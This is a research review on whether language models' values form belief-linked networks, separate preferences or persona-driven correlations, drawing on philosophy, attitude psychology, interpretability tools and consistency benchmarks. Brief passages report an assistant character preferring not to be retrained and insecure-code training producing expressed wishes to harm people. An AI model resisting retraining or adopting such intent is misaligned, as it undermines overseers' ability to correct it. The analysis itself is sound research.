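# Do language models hold values as a network of linked beliefs or as separate preferences?

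## What it means for one value to depend on a belief

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Such a model will almost always answer yes when asked whether knowledge is good, and it tends to favour some kinds of outcome over others when a prompt offers it a choice between two. Researchers infer a model's *values* from these answers and choices, and from the activity inside the model as it produces them. A value, in this sense, is the degree to which the model treats an outcome as good or bad.

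A model may rate knowledge as good because it treats knowledge as a route to success and rates success as good. Another model may have learned to rate knowledge as good from the many texts that praise learning, with no link to how it rates success. Nobody could tell the two apart in everyday use. But if both were persuaded that knowledge has no effect on success, the first should rate knowledge lower and the second should rate it as before. Researchers disagree about whether real models are more like the first or the second, or whether their values merely change together for some other reason, such as similar wording.

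### Intrinsic and instrumental value

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, David Hume imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he can give no further reason. Freedom from pain has *intrinsic value* for him, which means he values it for its own sake. Exercise has *instrumental value*, which means he values it because he believes it brings about something else he values. Each step from exercise to health to freedom from pain depends on a *means-end belief*, the belief that one outcome makes another more likely.

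Many things have both kinds of value. A student may enjoy knowing chemistry and also expect it to get her a job. Instrumental value can also be intense. A patient may want a drug more urgently than almost anything else, then lose all interest in it once she is cured.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, put the distinction into a formula. The value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the expected value of other outcomes:

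$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here *r(o)* is the intrinsic value of *o*, and the *x*'s are the outcomes on which *o* has some causal bearing, according to the agent's own picture of the world. The simple version of the Impact term compares two expected values, that is, two averages weighted by probability. One is for the case where *o* happens and the other for the case where it does not:

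$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x)P(x|o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|o)\big] - \big[V(x)P(x|\neg o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x|\neg o)\big]$$

A little algebra turns this into a product of two differences:

$$\text{Impact}(o,x) = \big[V(x) - V(\neg x)\big] \times \big[P(x|o) - P(x|\neg o)\big]$$

The first factor is how much better things are with *x* than without it. The second is the means-end belief expressed as a number. If either is zero, *o* has no value as a means to *x*.

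Suppose a model values success at 10, failure at 0, and knowledge for its own sake at 2. It believes the chance of success is 0.7 with knowledge and 0.3 without. Knowledge then raises the expected value of the outcome from 3 to 7, so it is worth 4 as a means and 6 in total. If the model comes to believe that the chance of success is 0.3 either way, the value of knowledge falls to 2. A model that values knowledge at 6 for its own sake would still value it at 6, even if it accepted the new belief just as readily. The table shows further changes.

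| Chance of success with and without knowledge | Value of success | Knowledge, valued partly as a means | Knowledge, valued at 6 for its own sake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 10 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

Some of these rows are easy to get wrong when designing an experiment. Knowledge loses its instrumental value if success becomes likely for everybody, just as it does if success becomes unlikely for everybody. De Font-Reaulx makes the same point about a flu vaccination, which has negligible value to a person who is already immune. Conversely, telling a model only that success has become rarer may not change the link. With chances of 0.5 and 0.1, the gap is still 0.4 and knowledge is still worth 6. The intrinsic part of the value stays the same whatever the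 model believes. A model whose values depend on its beliefs should therefore often show only a partial fall in the value it places on knowledge, and experimenters can't predict the size of that fall without some estimate of the intrinsic part.

The simple version needs two corrections. First, it has to separate causes from signs, which ordinary conditional probabilities don't do. If children of rich families both know more and succeed more, then learning that someone is knowledgeable raises the probability that they succeed, even if knowledge does nothing to help. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces *o* with *do(o)*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for bringing about an outcome from outside while leaving its usual causes unchanged. Second, it has to avoid double counting in longer chains. If knowledge leads to success and success leads to security, the value of success already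 includes some of the value of security, so a separate term for knowledge's effect on security would count that part again.

De Font-Reaulx proposed the formula for human values to address how an AI system could predict what people want in situations where they have never shown a preference. For example, he has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, because a scorpion threatens things the cousin almost certainly cares about, such as health. In support, he cites a large body of neuroscience on how people compute expected value. The formula states precisely what dependence would look like in a language model, but it doesn't yet give a reason to expect it there, because the evidence is about human brains and a model could arrive at the same evaluations by quite different means.

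A list of preferences cannot show whether one value depends on a belief. Economists usually represent preferences with a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of Miriam, who wants a vaccination because she wants to avoid the flu. A utility function can record that she values both being vaccinated and being free of flu, but not that she values the first because of the second. Similarly, both imaginary models above can have a 6 for knowledge and a 10 for success, and those numbers don't show that one model's 6 would drop if a belief changed. An observer who sees Miriam get vaccinated and concludes that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself has misread her, and has also missed the chance to infer that she wants to avoid the flu. De Font-Reaulx proposes recording the beliefs along with the values in a Bayesian network, a diagram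 in which arrows carry the probabilities that connect one outcome to another.

### Precedents in the psychology of attitudes

Psychologists built similar formulas decades earlier, under the name of *expectancy-value theory*. They wanted to explain attitudes, meaning a person's positive or negative feelings towards an object or idea. In Milton Rosenberg's version, as Tuncalp and Sheth describe it, an attitude depends on how far the person sees the object as helping or blocking certain valued states, and on how important those states are to the person. Martin Fishbein's version uses beliefs about the object's attributes and the person's evaluation of each attribute. Both multiply the two ratings and add up the products:

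$$A \propto \sum_i b_i e_i$$

where *b* is the strength of a belief and *e* the evaluation of what the belief is about. *Understanding Support for European Integration Across Generations* shows how this works in a survey. Participants rated how likely a vote in favour of European integration was to produce each of six outcomes, among them a loss of national identity, and then how good or bad each outcome would be. The researchers multiplied each pair of ratings and summed the results.

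Taken literally, the sum leaves out de Font-Reaulx's comparison with what would happen otherwise. Knowledge would score 0.7 × 10 = 7 as a means to success no matter how likely success was without it. The survey question is about what a vote would *produce*, which leaves the comparison to the respondent.

Tuncalp and Sheth tested the Rosenberg and Fishbein models on three brands of shampoo, using questionnaires from 282 people about lather, dandruff, smell and five other benefits. They found that a third model, Sheth's own, predicted attitudes better. One of their criticisms of the older models also applies outside consumer research: a summed score may track a person's attitude closely without showing which belief would have to change for the attitude to change. To find that out, someone has to change a belief and see whether the attitude changes too.

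In a 1972 doctoral thesis at Michigan State University, *Value Change, Perceived Instrumentality, and Attitude Change*, Hollen tested the effect of changing a value. Students ranked 18 values by importance, gave their opinions of a series of proposed social actions, and rated how far each action would help or hinder a particular value. A week later, some of them read a message designed to raise the importance of one value, a world of beauty. They then ranked it higher and became more favourable towards the actions they had earlier rated as serving it. The more useful they had thought an action, the more their attitude towards it improved. The tendency to turn against actions they had rated as hindering beauty was less clear. The changes had not faded a month later. This is a human example of the last row of the table above, where the value of the end changes while the means-end belief stays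 the same.

Changes of belief spread less predictably. Hollen reviewed a series of experiments by William McGuire, who asked people to rate the probability of statements that together formed an argument. In one set, the statements were that the city would outlaw any recreation that seriously endangered health, that pollution would make swimming at the local beaches such a danger, and that the city would therefore outlaw swimming there. When McGuire gave people messages arguing only that pollution would make swimming this dangerous, their belief that the city would outlaw it also rose. But wartime films that improved American recruits' opinion of the Royal Air Force's part in the Battle of Britain did not raise their general confidence in British fighting strength. In another study, a message in favour of letting Black families move into white neighbourhoods shifted attitudes on all five related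 issues measured, including whether Jewish officers should command white soldiers, but the size of the shifts did not follow the similarity of the issues. People may have applied one principle of equal treatment to every case, or they may simply have warmed to minorities in general.

Social scientists now often draw such systems as *belief networks*, in which points are beliefs and attitudes and lines are the connections between them. Lines based on correlations between survey answers show which attitudes go together, but not which supports which. The same caution applies to the best-known map of human values, the *Schwartz circle*. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic values in a ring, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. Benevolence sits next to universalism, a concern for all people and for nature, and both lie across from power and achievement.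 Neighbouring values share a motivation, but one need not be a means to the other. A model could therefore reproduce the whole circle even if none of its values depended on a belief.

### What counts as a belief in a language model

A model's values can depend on beliefs only if the model has beliefs. Here, a *belief* is a claim about the world that a model treats as true or likely across different questions and tasks. A single statement isn't enough to show a belief, because a model can say "knowledge leads to success" in one conversation and contradict it in the next.

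Researchers can look for beliefs inside the model. A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, then revises these lists through a series of steps called layers to assign probabilities to the next word. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from them. To build a probe for truth, a researcher runs many true and false sentences through the model, saves the activations, and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart using only the activations.

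A probe that sorts sentences well may still be detecting something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for judging whether a pattern of activations represents a belief, each a matter of degree. The first is *accuracy*, which requires that the beliefs a probe reads off be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Accuracy alone is a weak test. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes that did well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. They therefore also require *coherence*, which means that a belief should survive rephrasing and fit with logically related beliefs. A model that believes the cup is to the right of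 the dog should also believe the dog is to the left of the cup. The third standard, *uniformity*, requires that the same method of reading beliefs work across subjects, from cities to numbers. The evidence for uniformity was mixed, since other researchers had found that the pattern for truth differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

The remaining standard, *use*, requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces its output. This standard matters most for values. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with a person who is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher alters the activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the model was using the belief. If a probe can read "knowledge leads to success"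 but altering that representation doesn't change the model's behavior, none of the model's values depend on that representation.

Altering activations in this way is a form of *steering*, a term that also covers changing a model's behaviour through its prompt. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs. To make one, researchers commonly run the model on two contrasting sets of texts, such as cheerful and gloomy ones, and subtract the average activations for the gloomy set from those for the cheerful set. Adding the difference to the activations pushes the output towards cheerfulness. Steering can show that a pattern affects behaviour, which a probe alone cannot, but a single steering vector may change several things at once.

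A *sparse autoencoder* divides the activity more finely. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of components called *features*, using only a few at a time. Many features have a readable meaning, such as a particular city or a flattering tone. People assign these meanings after looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and the label may cover only part of what the feature does. Researchers can record when a feature is active, or turn it up or down to steer the model. To give a model a lasting new belief, they use synthetic document fine-tuning more often than any of these tools. This method trains the model further on generated documents that treat a claim as true.

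Some philosophers think a belief must do more than track the truth. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024) that a belief is a state that is supposed to be true, so a false belief is defective in a way that imagining something false is not. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text have the function of predicting text, and they could do that well even if they represented the world falsely. On their view, such a model generally has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can change the function of these states, so a model may have beliefs after that training. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward answers they think are true, which may be false.

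Hofweber and colleagues also offer a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim. The method is to ask the model whether the claim is true, then divide the total probability it gives to all the ways of saying yes by the total it gives to all the ways of saying yes or no. If "yes" gets 0.6, "no" gets 0.2 and evasive answers get the rest, the strength is 0.75. The same calculation could supply rough figures for the 0.7 and 0.3 in the knowledge example.

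A number drawn from one question is useful only if it predicts what the model does elsewhere, and there is now good evidence that for current models it can. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, players who might be the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to forecast. For each case, they used 16 prompts to get probabilities, ratings and decisions from the model. They assumed that all 16 responses depended on a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

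This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time and accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in responses. They were much worse for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them. Some of the prompts worded the same decision differently: act if the probability is above one third, act given that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, or take a bet at two to one. Weaker models changed their threshold with the wording, often requiring a higher probability before betting, while the strongest models largely did not. For the best models, asking for a probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the full estimate, so a stated probability is a fairly good measure of belief and is easy to obtain.

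Smolin and Wilder present this as a result about prediction, and grant that a sceptic could accept all of it and still deny that the models believe anything. The result is also limited as evidence about values. The unknowns were yes-or-no facts about a case described in the prompt, while "knowledge leads to success" is a general belief that a model would bring from training. The instructions in many of the prompts also supplied the costs and payoffs, and a model can combine a belief with values it is given and still hold its own values as separate judgments.

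To measure how changing a belief affects a value, a researcher needs many runs both before and after the change, because two runs of an unchanged model can already differ a good deal. Smolin and Wilder had two of the models write out their reasoning about a case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning the model had written before answering.

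## Three accounts of how a model's values are related

Suppose a language model rates both knowledge and success highly, and versions of the model that rate one higher tend to rate the other higher too. On the *network account*, means-end beliefs and other reasons connect the model's values, so the model values knowledge partly for what it leads to. On the *separate-preferences account*, the model learned each judgment separately, and a different kind of context triggers each one. On the *common-cause account*, something else affects both values at once, such as similar wording, frequent co-occurrence in human text, or a character the model has adopted. Few of the people who developed these ideas were writing mainly about language models, and many would accept some mixture of the three accounts.

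### The network account

In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training could push an AI system towards a few general values. He uses the term "value systematization" for the process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. He compares this to the history of science, in which Newton's mechanics turned out to be a special case of general relativity. Someone who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring above all about total welfare, has made a similar change to their values. A preference for simplicity favours such a change, while the tendency to keep existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, works against it.

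Neural networks tend towards simple solutions, and developers often strengthen this tendency with techniques such as weight decay, which penalises large numbers in a network's internal settings. In grokking, a network that has stopped improving on its training data becomes much better at new cases after further training. The standard explanation is that training favours simple solutions that generalise well. Ngo summarises value systematization as "grokking values".

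Suppose training has rewarded a model for telling the truth, keeping promises, warning people of danger and refusing to help with fraud. The model could store these as four separate values, or it could store one value, the welfare of the people it deals with, and derive the four from its beliefs about what helps and harms them. It needs those beliefs anyway to predict text, so the general value adds little complexity. This fits Ngo's point that a value is simple or complex relative to the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. A general value also gives answers where separate rules give none. For example, a person committed to honesty and to kindness, but to no more general value that explains both, has no way to decide what to say when the truth would hurt.

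Systematization can turn an end into a means. In one of Ngo's examples, someone who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its effects, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Another example uses moral foundations theory, which identifies five bases of moral judgment. Ngo suggests that many Westerners now treat four of them as means to the fifth, care and the avoidance of harm. This would explain why they are less likely to condemn harmless acts that break a taboo, such as consensually eating dead people.

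One value can be linked to another as an instance of it or as a means to it. Telling a patient the truth may be an instance of respecting her, and no discovery about consequences would change that. It may also be a means of getting her to take her medicine, and a discovery about consequences could break that link. The network account allows both kinds of link, but an experiment that changes a belief about causes can only break links between means and ends.

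One commenter on Ngo's post asked why an agent that cares about several things for their own sake would ever replace them with the simpler value behind them. The commenter argued that the agent might use the simpler value as a shortcut in planning, but would keep checking it against what it cared about. Ngo replied that the original values are often too poorly defined to settle hard cases, and that a capable mind would notice and correct thinking that doesn't make sense. This is plausible for a philosopher revising her ethics, but it is less clear what would do the noticing and correcting in a network during training. The commenter had already objected that the human examples mostly come from people doing moral philosophy.

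Ngo calls the idea speculative, and it concerns humans and future AI systems with general intelligence more than the language models of 2023. He expects early systems of this kind to be more conservative than people, because large networks have less need to compress what they learn. The post also describes an opposite process, in which an AI system that values resources in general may come to value money instead if it is trained further only in settings where money is the sole resource.

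De Font-Reaulx's scorpion example also supports the network account, though in humans. He contrasts that kind of inference with Spotify's predictions of which unfamiliar bands a listener will enjoy, which are made from correlations in data from many people. Correlations are little help with an outcome without precedent, such as a new kind of catastrophe. If a language model sensibly judges outcomes that seem unprecedented, it might therefore be working from its other values, although its training data is so large that it may often contain a close enough precedent.

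### The separate-preferences account

Developers shape a model's values through a great many small corrections. One might strengthen whatever in the network contributed to a polite refusal to explain how to steal a car, and another whatever contributed to praise for a student's curiosity. Neither correction requires the model to link theft to harm or curiosity to success. A model could therefore do well throughout training with thousands of unconnected judgments, each dependent on cues like those present when the model learned it.

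Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed the most detailed theory of this kind, *shard theory*, in 2022. A shard is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which affects decisions when friends are around or come to mind.

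Psychologists study a similar contrast between goal-directed actions and habits. According to *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia*, a goal-directed action depends on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action will cause it. A habit develops through gradual reinforcement, and familiar surroundings or recent responses trigger it without any anticipation of the goal. The two can look identical as long as the action still produces the desired outcome.

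Shard theory allows links between values and beliefs. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* (2024), a reply that draws on psychology and neuroscience, retells the theory's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab at the pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to model where it might be. These steps are means to juice, and the last requires beliefs about the world. Shards can also interact. Ngo, who is sympathetic to the theory, describes it as separate motivations negotiating over what the agent will do. Ngo objects that such negotiations could leave some motivations with almost no power. An AI system could therefore begin with many separate shards and systematize them later. A pure separate-preferences account, with no links at all, is more extreme than anything Turner and Pope proposed.

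Shard theory is about humans and agents that learn from rewards. In an interview with Pope, the podcast AXRP (2023) described it as a perspective that looks for what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. *Shard Theory*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to both artificial and biological networks. Udell's (2022) overview, also titled *Shard Theory*, was more cautious about language models, and its confident predictions were about reinforcement-learning agents. A language model learns most of what it knows by predicting text, with no reward for reaching an outcome, so the story about the friend's smile fits its later training better than its earlier training.

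### The common-cause account

Values can be correlated simply because people talk about them in similar ways. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, studied surveys about leadership, motivation and work. Someone who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably also agree with "I do not want to quit this job", because the two mean almost the same thing. The researchers measured similarity of meaning with text algorithms, one of which learned from newspaper articles, business magazines and press releases. These measures used none of the respondents' answers, yet they explained 60 to 86% of the variance in the response patterns, except in a personality test. The respondents were human, but the result matters for language models because algorithms that had no opinions about work reproduced much of the pattern from statistics about words.

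Similar wording, however, explains little about how values spread in training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on 49 values, one at a time, and measured changes in 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude, using scenarios in which two values conflicted. The similarity of two values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one would affect the other, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it applied the values in context, and reached a correlation of 0.45. Any common cause would therefore have to involve how the values show up in behaviour, which the descriptions alone do not capture.

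An adopted character could be such a cause. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that predicting the next word requires a language model to infer what sort of author is writing. He demonstrated this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of propositions, some believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions from a single author, without labeling the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles. A simple classifier could identify the author's type 98% of the time from the network's internal activity halfway through an article. When he set the network's internal state to the average for the first type of author, it produced that author's propositions 89% of the time.

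The propositions in this encyclopedia appeared together because the same author believed them, and none had to be a reason for any other. A language model could likewise praise both knowledge and success because it is continuing the text of an author who admires both. Andreas adds that when a model is trained on text by people who disagree, the model as a whole need not hold any belief, since the beliefs belong to the authors it imitates.

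*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies this idea to present-day AI assistants. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people, since a person who writes such code is more likely to want to harm others. Marks, Lindsey and Olah are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains.

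### Why correlation cannot settle the question

A strong correlation between two values fits the network account and the common-cause account equally well. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved a precise version of this point for yes-or-no answers. Let *x* be +1 for yes and −1 for no. In one simple model, every answer pulls the others towards agreement, and the probability of a whole set of answers is proportional to

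$$\exp\Big(\sum_i \delta_i x_i + s^2\Big), \qquad s = \sum_i x_i$$

Here *δ* is the general tendency to say yes to a particular question, and the squared sum makes agreement more likely. In a rival model, the answers have no effect on each other, and all of them depend on a hidden quantity *θ*. An identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used turns the first formula into the second:

$$e^{s^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{2s\theta - \theta^2}\,d\theta$$

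On the right, *s* is no longer squared, so the expression splits into one factor for each answer, which means the answers are independent for any fixed *θ*. The two models give the same probabilities, so no amount of survey data could distinguish them. Kruis and Maris use several hidden quantities to extend the result to models in which each pair of answers has its own link strength. They also show that selection can produce the same pattern. For instance, if developers release only language models that pass some test, two unrelated values that both help a model pass could appear connected among the released models.

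A means-end link runs in one direction, whereas the influence in these formulas is mutual. That direction cannot be identified from a correlation, which is the same number both ways.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that from GPT-2 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models converged on an increasingly compact and coherent core of values. It also reports that training Bloom-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama3.1-8B to follow instructions concentrated their values in a smaller region and shifted the centre. These findings have the same ambiguity, because either systematization or training that settles a model more firmly into one character would produce this pattern.

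### What each account predicts

The accounts make different predictions about what else changes when a researcher changes one thing in a model. The table lists the predictions of each account in its pure form.

| Test | Network account | Separate-preferences account | Common-cause account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the same values in many wordings and settings | Answers mostly agree, and the value of a means fits the value of its end and the strength of the belief connecting them | Answers agree within a familiar kind of context and often conflict between contexts | Answers agree while the character or wording stays similar, and shift together when it changes |
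| Break the belief that knowledge leads to success | Knowledge loses value and success does not | Neither changes | Neither changes, or both do if the message also affects the character |
| Steer one value | Raising the value of success raises that of knowledge, but raising the intrinsic value of knowledge leaves success alone | Only the steered value changes | Associated values move together, whichever one is steered |
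| Edit one factual belief, so that the model believes employers now hire by lottery | Interview skills lose value as a way to get a job, as does anything else that rested on the old belief, and other values stay the same | The model accepts the fact and its values stay the same | Values change if they are close to the new belief in wording or suit the character it suggests, whether or not they rested on the old one |

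Consistency across questions is the weakest of these tests. Widespread inconsistency would count against a single network, but consistency could come from a network, a stable character, or separate judgments that happen to be well trained.

Steering is more informative, because the network account predicts a difference between the effect of value A on value B and the effect of B on A. Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on this, although they trained the models on values instead of steering them. They compared their table of effects with a symmetrical version, normally made by averaging the effects in the two directions. The two tables had a correlation of 0.89, which implies a correlation of only about 0.6 between the effects in the two directions. The first figure is higher because the averaged table is half made up of the original, so even a table with no symmetry would score about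 0.71. Much of the spread therefore runs both ways, as the common-cause account predicts, but some links could also be one-way. Noise could explain some of the asymmetry. The researchers also did not choose pairs of values in which one was a means to the other, so the result does not directly test the network account.

### The separating test

The clearest way to distinguish the accounts is to weaken the model's belief that knowledge leads to success, then check whether the value it places on knowledge falls while the value it places on success stays the same. In the earlier worked example, the value of knowledge should fall from 6 to 2 and the value of success should stay at 10.

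Researchers who study animal learning have used the same logic for decades. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a procedure in which an animal learns to press a lever for food and then starts getting food whether it presses or not. The animal presses less, which indicates that its behaviour depended on the link between pressing and food. Experimenters measure this link by the same difference in probabilities as in de Font-Reaulx's formula. A companion procedure keeps the link but lowers the value of the outcome. In the schizophrenia research, people learned to push a vending machine one way for M&Ms and the other way for crackers, and then found out, for example, that the M&Ms were infested with cockroaches. The equivalent test for a language model is to lower the value of success and see whether knowledge loses value too.

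A model could pass the separating test for the wrong reason. A text arguing that knowledge does not help people succeed is likely to contain many unflattering sentences about knowledge, and the model might rate knowledge lower just because of them. Researchers could compare the result with that of a text stating that nearly everyone now succeeds, whatever they know. This text is good news and need not disparage knowledge, but the network account predicts the same fall in its rating. A gloomy text that lowers the chance of success equally with and without knowledge should leave the rating at 6. Researchers should also check a value unrelated to the belief, such as friendship, in case the text has changed the model's values in general.

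A failure is also hard to interpret. The model may not have accepted the new belief, so researchers need to test the belief separately, with questions worded differently from the text. Or the model may have accepted it without revising a value it first acquired as a means. Ngo points out that an agent can save effort by storing instrumental goals and pursuing them by default, as utilitarians usually do. People can also know that an action no longer affects an outcome and still act as before. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* reports this in people with that disorder, using a version of the lever experiment. If a model accepts the new belief and still rates knowledge at 6, the value does not currently depend on the belief, but may have earlier in training.

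Real models may well combine these accounts. Marks and colleagues reason that because the Claude character prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will also prefer not to be retrained to answer them. The second preference depends on the first, so the two form a small network, but both come with the character. A value could therefore pass the separating test when the model plays one character and fail it when the model plays another. The combination may also vary by subject. Ngo observes that people feel a strong urge to systematize their morals but hardly any to systematize their taste in food, so a result for knowledge and success might not hold for other pairs of values. Dependence can also be partial within a single pair. If the value placed on knowledge falls by 1 point where the formula predicts 4, it depends on the belief, but much less than it would in a pure network.

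## Whether a model's stated values hold together across questions and settings

In the separating test, a drop in a model's rating of knowledge from 6 to 2 means nothing if the same model, without any intervention, rates knowledge at 6 in one conversation and 2 in the next. Any claim about structure therefore requires some stability. The stability need not be perfect, because researchers can average over many runs as long as the answers scatter around a fixed centre. *Do LLMs Have Values?* used 150,000 queries per model and found that answers varied from run to run but kept returning to the same region. Some models varied much more than others, with a spread of 0.480 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.080 for GPT-4.1.

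Stability alone would not show that a model's values form a network of linked beliefs, since separate preferences or a steady character could also produce it. A network might be the least stable of the three, because its values should change whenever a conversation changes the beliefs they depend on.

### Correlations within a single session

People who care a lot about independence tend to care about novelty too, and less about conformity, as the Schwartz circle predicts. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's answers within one session fit together in the same way. The study used a 57-item questionnaire, with three items for each of 19 values, in which respondents rate how similar imaginary people are to them. Six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, answered it 300 times under each of five prompts. The researchers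 ran everything at two temperatures (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) and compared the results with data from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others gave the model a persona, using a title and surname, a few demographic details, or a short character sketch the model had written earlier. The last, called the Value Anchor, added an instruction to answer as a person committed to one value, such as "obeying all rules and laws".

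The models' average value rankings were mostly close to the human ones, with correlations often above 0.8. The main exception was GPT-4 with the basic prompt. It ranked obedience to rules first and caring for people close to oneself 18th, whereas humans ranked them 16th and first, respectively.

Rankings don't show which values go together, so Rozen and colleagues also drew a map for each model and prompt, placing strongly correlated values near each other. They rotated each map to fit the human one and added up the squared distances between matching values, so a perfect match would score 0. The basic prompt scored between 0.42 and 0.92, and the Value Anchor between 0.10 and 0.23. The other prompts usually fell in between, although the prompt with demographic details scored slightly better than the Value Anchor for Gemma 2 27B at the higher temperature.

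The poor result for the basic prompt is weaker evidence against organised values than it looks, because correlations can only be measured when ratings vary. A model with perfectly stable values would give the same ratings in all 300 sessions, and the models' ratings did vary little under this prompt. Their inconsistent ratings of items that measure the same value are more damaging, because even a model with separate preferences should rate those items consistently.

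With the Value Anchor, the variation came from the experimenters, who named a different value in each prompt. The models also rated the neighbouring values higher, and in five of the six models the ratings fell smoothly with distance from the named value around the circle. The prompt never mentioned the neighbours, so the models must have learned which values tend to occur together in people. But the prompt asked the models to imitate a person, and the common-cause account predicts that they would do this well. The questionnaire cannot show whether a model rates one value higher *because* it serves another.

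*Teaching Values to Machines* (2026), a follow-up, found a similar result. Prompts that described a value produced the expected oppositions, such as the one between conservation and openness to change, more reliably than prompts that only named the value. A fuller description of the character seems to make the answers more coherent.

There is some evidence that models' values are organized consistently across different kinds of prompt. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) derived five values from what models write. Social responsibility, rule-following and rationality were positively correlated with one another and negatively correlated with risk-taking. The relative strength of a model's values had an average correlation of 0.87 between psychological questions and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. This suggests the values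 are fairly stable, but a cautious character would produce the same grouping.

### Opposite framings and longer answers

Users ask models for help with arguments, not for the ratings that questionnaires collect. In *VAL-Bench*, Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025) tested whether a model keeps to one position when the request presupposes an answer. They generated about 115,000 pairs of prompts from the sections of Wikipedia articles that cover controversies. One prompt might ask the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the other why it believes they are a necessary part of development. Another model rated how well the two answers agreed, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100. A pair scored 100 if the model refused both prompts and 50 if it refused only one.

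| Model | Consistency score | Answers refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 30.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 235B, with reasoning | 57.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 235B, without reasoning | 42.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.6 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.5 Air, before any assistant training | 7.4 | 0.1 |

The Claude scores are closer to the practical maximum than they appear, because the judging model gave an average of only 81.5 to pairs of answers that the researchers wrote to agree. Human raters gave those pairs 99. For the Claude models, the published refusal rates don't support Gupta and colleagues' claim that refusals explain much of the difference between models. With every pair containing a refusal removed, Haiku 3.5 would still score about 71 and Sonnet 4 about 69. Neutral answers based on a lack of information may have raised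 the scores more, since they made up 24% of Sonnet 4's responses and two neutral answers count as consistent.

GPT-5 usually argued whichever side the prompt gave it. A debating coach can do the same and still have firm opinions, so a low score may reflect a willingness to argue the assigned position rather than a lack of stable values. The model without assistant training scored lowest, as expected of a system that simply continues the text it is given.

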